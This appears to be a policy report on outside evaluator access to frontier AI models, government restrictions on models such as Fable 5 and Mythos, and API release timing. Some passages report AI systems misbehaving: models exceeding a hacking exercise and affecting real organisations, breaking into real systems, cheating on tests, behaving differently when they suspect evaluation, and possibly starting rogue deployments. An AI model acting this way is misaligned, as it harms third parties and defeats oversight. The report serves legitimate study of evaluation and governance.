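| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the filters' verdicts | The developer's test methods, more detail on tools and settings | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities, and how well the safeguards resist attack |
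| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning by the evaluator's own method, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | The limits of the model's abilities, including any it may be hiding, and whether the developer's own claims hold up |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates, AL2 for models with much greater abilities, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any it does create. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

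Some evaluators have received less access than even AL1 requires. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat the ones that failed.

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. If a model gives a particular one-word answer 1% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 10,000 sampled answers to estimate that rate within about 0.2 percentage points. Log-probabilities could give the rate in a single query, although they work less well for a model that reasons before it answers.

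None of these levels requires the developer to hand over the weights. Evaluators can send instructions through a special API, which runs their experiments on the developer's computers and returns the results. In the fullest version, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", the evaluator can run any procedure on the model except copying it. Charnock and colleagues would add accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the evaluators do and confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could go to the developer's offices.

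These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. People who test models for several companies may also carry one company's secrets to another. A developer has good reason to choose evaluators carefully, but less reason to refuse them all, since it already trusts its own employees with the same information.

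### What AISI found with the safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI deliberately left no way in, and the network went through a security design review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

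AISI ran all three models without their cyber safeguards, which let it compare the models themselves. A filter would probably have blocked a customer who tried the same attack through the public API, and the customer might have concluded that the new models were no better at hacking than Sol. If OpenAI had made its filters stricter with the new models, those models might even have looked worse.

Twelve successes are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be a large change from a model that always failed. The setting raises bigger doubts, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with staff who respond to alarms might have stopped the models. The test also can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented the attack. That would take a separate test with the safeguards on.

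Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

A test like this needs only AL1, because nobody has to look inside the model. Switching off the filters may therefore be the most valuable addition to a customer's access when evaluators want to know what a model can do.

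Removing a model's safeguards also makes testing more dangerous, so an evaluator that asks for this needs a laboratory that can contain the model. Earlier in 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard in such tests.

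### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI research reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article. The model may consider the possibility without believing it, and it may behave the same way whether or not it expects a test. But if it behaves better when it expects one, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

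The 4% of runs without such thoughts are too few for an easy comparison. A set of 500 runs would include about 20 of them. If the model misbehaved in 5% of such runs, an evaluator would still have a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Raw reasoning helps evaluators notice when a model suspects a test, but a model can also suspect one without writing it down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that mentions of being tested were far rarer from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, which could mean that Sol noticed fewer tests or wrote less about them. Newer models can also do more without writing anything. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about six minutes.

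Evaluators who can read a model's activations can check whether it suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic's own investigators did this for Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of their audit transcripts they found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

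An evaluator with AL3 access could investigate that directly by running a test once normally and once with the relevant internal activity suppressed, then comparing the model's behaviour. The suppression might have other effects, so the evaluator would also need to check it on harmless tasks. Anthropic's figure will remain hard to verify until an outside evaluator gets such access.

Records of real use would show evaluators how a model behaves when there is no test for it to detect. But these records contain customers' private data, so a developer might have to limit evaluators to its own employees' conversations with the model.

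Some misbehaviour counts as evidence even if the model suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Evaluators therefore shouldn't dismiss an attack just because the model decided that it was in a simulation.

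### Who has access, and on whose terms

The British and American governments get most of their access through agreements with developers. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute now called CAISI test major new models before and after release. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies have also given the two institutes details of their safeguards and several versions of their filters to attack.

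The EU asks for more in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. For monitoring after release, the code calls for access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least AL1. Its wording is open to interpretation, though, and one of its standards is the "best practice" accepted among developers, so companies could keep that standard low by all giving little access.

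The EU's AI Act gives regulators a stronger power, which applies whether or not a developer has signed an agreement. Under Article 92, the European Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a developer that refuses. However, this investigative power doesn't guarantee an outside test before each release.

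Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, points out that American states have begun to legislate in the absence of a federal law. One of Liu's examples is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, though a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

Private evaluators depend on the companies even more than governments do. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and these companies give it free use of their models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. This requirement can protect secrets, but readers can't know what METR would have written without it.

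### Models that stay inside the company

A check before public release can come months after employees start using a model, or never happen if the developer doesn't release it. If the gap were as long as GPT-4's 218 days, a check in the last 20 business days before release would begin after about 190 days of possible internal use. The US government's voluntary review has the same problem, because its 30 days are counted back from the first release to trusted partners.

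A company's own use of its models may also be more dangerous than its customers' use. Employees can give a model access to the company's code and computers, including those that train its successors. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that its own use of its models is more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers. The report covers some unreleased models and describes how Anthropic reviews a model before internal use and monitors it afterwards, but it is Anthropic's assessment of itself.

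In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try and whether the companies' security would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down, though it expected this to become easier for them within months.

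This report was more independent than METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol because the four companies had no right to approve it. But they could remove private information about themselves, and any company could leave without METR saying so, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little to do with its main conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

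Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

METR wants every frontier developer to accept periodic assessments of its internal AI use, whether or not it is about to release a model. METR tentatively planned to repeat its own assessment in late 2026. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, calls for Congress to make third-party evaluation compulsory. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use,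 but the developers write these summaries themselves.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators on site could examine a model before employees began to rely on it, and a company couldn't end the arrangement because it disliked the findings. They would need the expertise to recognise a problem and the independence to report it after months of working beside the people responsible. The bill had one Republican backer in early December, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

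## Who decides which customers may use the strongest models?

Until June 2026, the developers decided. In April, Anthropic chose about 50 organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI vetted customers for its hacking models. Then a US government order took two of Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide. The government let one of them return for an approved list of users, and it asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group of customers. No law sets out who should get a frontier model or how a rejected customer can object.

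### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it had no plans to sell the model to the general public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage. After that, members would pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

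The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

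Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Glasswing's members could use that time to fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. The head start may have been shorter than Anthropic hoped, since Z.ai may have had a comparable open-weight model by September.

By June, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. For a similar project covering 41 open-source programs, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 858 possible flaws and 143 fixes that maintainers have accepted, or one fix for every six findings. Some findings may be false alarms, but giving more people the model won't help much if nobody has time to deal with what it finds.

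Glasswing's first members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Their software runs on so many computers that an independent body would probably have chosen them too. The effect on competition is harder to defend. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had the model from the start, while smaller security firms outside the programme had to compete without it. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the best tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most 0.1% of that number.

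### How large was the advance?

The case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on how much better it was than models anyone could already buy. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding software flaws separately from writing code to exploit them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, was two or three months ahead of that trend.

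The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked very thoroughly. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better assessments of how serious a flaw is.

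These results support restricting the ability to write exploits more than restricting the search for flaws. A hospital software company outside Glasswing could have done much of the searching with an ordinary model, if it had the money. For such a company, the free usage may have been worth as much as the better model.

### Applying for access

OpenAI lets security professionals apply to its own programme, Daybreak, which it divided into two levels in August. Daybreak Blue reduces the filtering around some ordinary models for defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people who have permission to test a system by attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95% of the advanced hacking requests in one test. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol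 completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber did not beat Sol on every test of skill, so a large part of Red's advantage is that its model refuses less often.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so independent researchers generally can't use it with fewer refusals, however good their record. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others with little money, which partly addresses the complaint that big companies always go first.

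Anthropic moved closer to this system in October, when it opened three levels of access to security teams that apply and transferred Glasswing's members to one of them. Vetted biologists can now apply for Mythos as well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the model costs $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, so vetting rather than price limits who can use it.

Google has also limited access to a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Only selected users could try it on October 28, when it took first place on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

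### From a voluntary review to a ban

The American government had been discussing Mythos since April. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in bank leaders to discuss the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that the government approve AI models the way it approves new medicines. Technology executives objected, and President Trump postponed an order planned for May 21. He signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. Developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they shared it with others, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

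Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable a greeting about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows the model answering until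 9:59 p.m., when the API began returning an error that recommended Opus 4.8 instead.

The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the weakness Amazon's researchers found could help someone build a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. In Sacks's view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

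Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company pointed out that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It also argued that no developer can stop every such technique, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases.

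The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this weakness was. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the ban. Officials may have had other evidence, but they didn't include it in the letter.

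The limits then changed several times in less than four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general sale | Vetted partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Nobody | Approved US companies and agencies | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | On general sale | Vetted organisations | Approved customers |
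| July 8 | On general sale | Vetted organisations | Cleared for general release |

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made enough progress to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This would make sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since anyone could be a Fable customer.

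The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration had approved, although it had planned a general launch. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but also that a gradual release made sense because it couldn't predict all the risks of such a capable model.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign staff to work on the government's concerns. The company also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks.

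### Can using a hosted model be an export?

The Commerce Department's authority comes from rules that limit foreign sales of weapons-related technology. Under these rules, it can send a company a confidential letter requiring a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

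If a company in California shows controlled technology to a German engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export, even if the technology never leaves the country. The rule applies only when the company releases the technology to the engineer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a prompt counts as a release.

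If a German employee of the contract company asks Fable to summarise a lease, the lease goes to Anthropic's servers and a summary comes back, but she never sees the model's weights, design or code. The department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if nothing reveals the technology itself. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Anthropic's own foreign engineers do have access to the technology itself if they work directly with the weights. The legal argument for applying the controls is therefore stronger for these engineers, who might repair the model's safeguards, than for the customers the government was worried about.

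The government could reply that distillation lets a customer extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Harvard essay counters that someone can laboriously work out ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule excludes that version anyway. Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers the government another argument. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that explained how to build certain hacking tools might itself be an export. That would support controls on such answers, but it could justify banning foreigners from the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers.

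The letter covered people from every country, although the rule it cited was about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both express doubt that remote use of a model is an export. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 to challenge the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide. The weakness of the legal argument gives a provider little protection in practice, because a company with 90 minutes to comply has to switch off the model before it can argue its case.

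### The review and its unpublished rules

The review in the June order is separate from export controls. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, describes the following steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
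2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen important systems.

The order also says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release, although many news reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner, specify how long the partners' early access lasts or guarantee that other customers will ever get the model. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had a model to themselves for 12 days, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers did, the public would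 wait six weeks. At the recent pace of releases, that would take up most of the time before the developer's next model. Developers could reduce the added delay by running their own safety tests during the same weeks.

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework with developers. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but said nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government still hadn't published it on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. The government does not appear to have published it since.

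Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If American officials had to approve that access, Britain's AISI might have less time, or none, to test new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary review can miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part. It also warns that government systems holding confidential details of many models would attract spies and hackers.

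### Is this licensing in practice?

The CSIS article on Trump's order predicted that it would change little, because most large American developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable ten days after Trump signed the order.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban made the voluntary review compulsory in practice. Anthropic had refused a request and lost two models, and when OpenAI received a request two weeks later, it agreed. Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system an involuntary approval regime, and the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever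 someone reports a flaw.

The government is not publicly known to have blocked any model permanently. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol's limits lasted 12 days, and both companies have since released stronger models. But even if officials approve every model, the system is still licensing if companies don't dare release one without approval. OpenAI's decision in June suggests that it didn't feel free to do so.

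Security is a good reason to give the government some control. A model that can write cyberattacks may harm hospitals and banks that never chose to use it, while its developer earns money from each additional customer. Intelligence agencies may also know about threats that a developer doesn't. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no laboratory should make such decisions alone. Amodei agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and the Center for American Progress says the executive branch may sometimes need to act. These critics mainly object to the lack of rules.

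Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding how the government chooses trusted partners or what a company can do if it disagrees. If the procedure is secret, a business planning around a new model can't estimate when it will get access.

The fear of favouritism follows an earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company asked the Pentagon to rule out using them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the Fable ban, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans at the time for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking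 abilities. But it soon asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts against the idea that it was only punishing Anthropic.

Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps calling its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The warnings were a good reason to examine Fable closely, but they can't show whether this particular weakness was dangerous.

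The government also wants to use the models it reviews. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An official who helps choose a model's first customers may therefore also be negotiating to buy it. The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other's.

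The system could also protect companies that are already large. Just Security notes that the order has agencies design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. A law firm quickly advised clients to approach the agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. A big bank can do that more easily than a start-up with ten employees. But Glasswing also favoured large organisations, and a company that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down has no legal right to access. Moving the decision to the government could make it fairer if the government had to give reasons and answer to a court, but at present it has to do neither.

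### Customers outside the United States

The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that the ban treated a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin as equally dangerous. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found the policy absurd because the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

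Few businesses can have depended on Fable, because it had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the contract company had been in Berlin, it could have changed the model's name in its program to Opus 4.8 and carried on with slightly worse summaries. A ban on every Claude model would do much more damage. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries.

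Companies in the United States would also have trouble if only foreigners lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them to find every tool that might send a request to a controlled model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model. For example, a French programmer at an American bank might use a coding assistant without knowing that it runs on Fable. The bank would have to check the nationality of its staff and contractors, then either block the foreigners from using Fable or move everyone to another model.

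For foreign governments, the loss of Mythos may matter more than the loss of Fable. Glasswing had just expanded to organisations in more than 15 countries, and many of those organisations were in critical industries. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, it went to American organisations. A foreign water company using the same software as an American one could be just as exposed to attack, but it had to wait for access. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, says the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

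William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, explains in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* why strict limits can backfire. Buyers who lose access to American technology turn to worse products whose supply they can rely on, and their money helps foreign suppliers improve them. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Loose controls let some exports reach China or Russia, and Reinsch thinks no policy avoids both problems. RANE, a risk consultancy, also expects limits on American models to help Chinese companies sell abroad (*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

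These are mostly predictions, and Anthropic's accounts don't show customers leaving in large numbers. Its revenue still grew strongly in the third quarter, just after the ban. A short interruption may not make a company change suppliers, especially when its current supplier has the best model. Governments plan for longer and worse interruptions, and might pay for a domestic alternative even if their companies don't want one.

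A government that wants to avoid depending on Washington could run Kimi on its own servers, but it would then depend on Moonshot, and indirectly on Beijing, for new versions. Training a comparable model at home would remove that dependence, but few countries can afford it, and most would still need foreign chips. A cheaper precaution is to keep a tested open-weight model ready for essential services and use American models for everything else. Those services would get worse during a ban but keep working.

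### Proposals for clearer rules

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is to switch models on and off. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but the executive would have to disclose the decision, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The Center mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The Frontier Act had not become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

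The June order could provide part of such a system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable compulsory review would need a government test for dangerous abilities. Besides hacking, Amodei's proposal would test for help with biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes those risks grow faster. A law based on either idea would apply to every developer that reached the threshold, so officials would have less room to single out a company they disliked.

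Others doubt that export controls can work at all. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading abroad and should concentrate on regulating it at home. Their argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models will have in a few months. It is weaker against a brief pause while a developer repairs a safeguard, because the government may need only a few weeks.

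A narrower order would have avoided much of the harm in June. Providers already refuse requests from countries they don't serve, so Anthropic could have blocked users in specified hostile countries without shutting out everyone else. Some people would have got around the block with a VPN, but a ban on all foreigners has the same problem unless the provider checks every user's passport. Congress could also require the government to state its evidence and give the provider a few days' notice unless an attack is under way, and could make the ban end automatically unless a court extends it. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, officials would probably have had little trouble persuading a judge to extend the ban.

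## Will the API remain the main route to the best models?

The API is still the main route to the best models for most paying customers. Between June and November 2026, six leading closed models reached the general API within two weeks of their announcement. But Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published results from internal models that customers couldn't use.

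The delay in the table is the time between a model's announcement and the day any paying developer in a supported country could use it through an API.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Who had it first | General API access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Project Glasswing members | Never | No general release |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | All paying customers | June 9, but offline from June 12 to July 1 | None |
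| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | About 20 approved customers | July 9 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Vetted Daybreak organisations | September 3 or soon after | A few days at most |
| Muse Wonder | October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | Selected cyber defenders | November 10 | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | All paying customers | November 9 | None |
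| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | All paying customers | November 17 | None |

The sources differ slightly on when GPT-6 Astra reached the API. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release to September 3, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that day that API developers would get the model "in the coming days". The date for Carbon comes from Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

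The delays haven't grown since June, and the two newest models had none. The longest delay was the 63 days before Fable 5 gave the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Six releases are too few to establish a trend. The table can't include models that labs never announce. The delay also excludes the time before the announcement, when employees and government testers may already have the model.

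The labs now restrict particular abilities more than whole models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to approved organisations. Google limits a more permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon, intended for defensive security work, to customers on an approved list, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

These vetted customers still use an API. Glasswing's members reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud services. The API could therefore remain the main technical route to the best models even if most customers were no longer allowed to use it.

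### Broad access after a short delay

Dean Ball made the economic case for broad access in late June, when Fable was offline and OpenAI had just restricted GPT-5.6 Sol. Ball, a former White House adviser, was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, he argues that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. After that, competitors catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay is expensive.

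The recent pace of releases supports him. Cloutier and colleagues found that a lab replaces its best model after 51 days on average. At that pace, a 13-day delay uses up a quarter of the model's time at the top. The lab loses less than a quarter of its revenue, because customers can keep buying the older model while they wait. But a three-month delay would leave the new model out of date before most customers could try it.

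Ball also argues that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that labs will sell to the whole world. He says nobody is building a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 companies chosen by the government. News from October shows how much this financing depends on customers. Patience reports that the Australian data-centre company Firmus cancelled its stock market listing after investors were asked to value it at more than $30 billion on $51 million of annual revenue. Lambda, which had customers under contract, could still borrow $1 billion. If the labs could sell only to a short list of companies, lenders would have less reason to trust the labs' contracts.

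This is a good argument against limiting sales to 100 companies, but a weaker one against closing the API. A lab could keep the same data centres busy with its own chatbot and coding agent. OpenAI already has more than a billion weekly users of such products.

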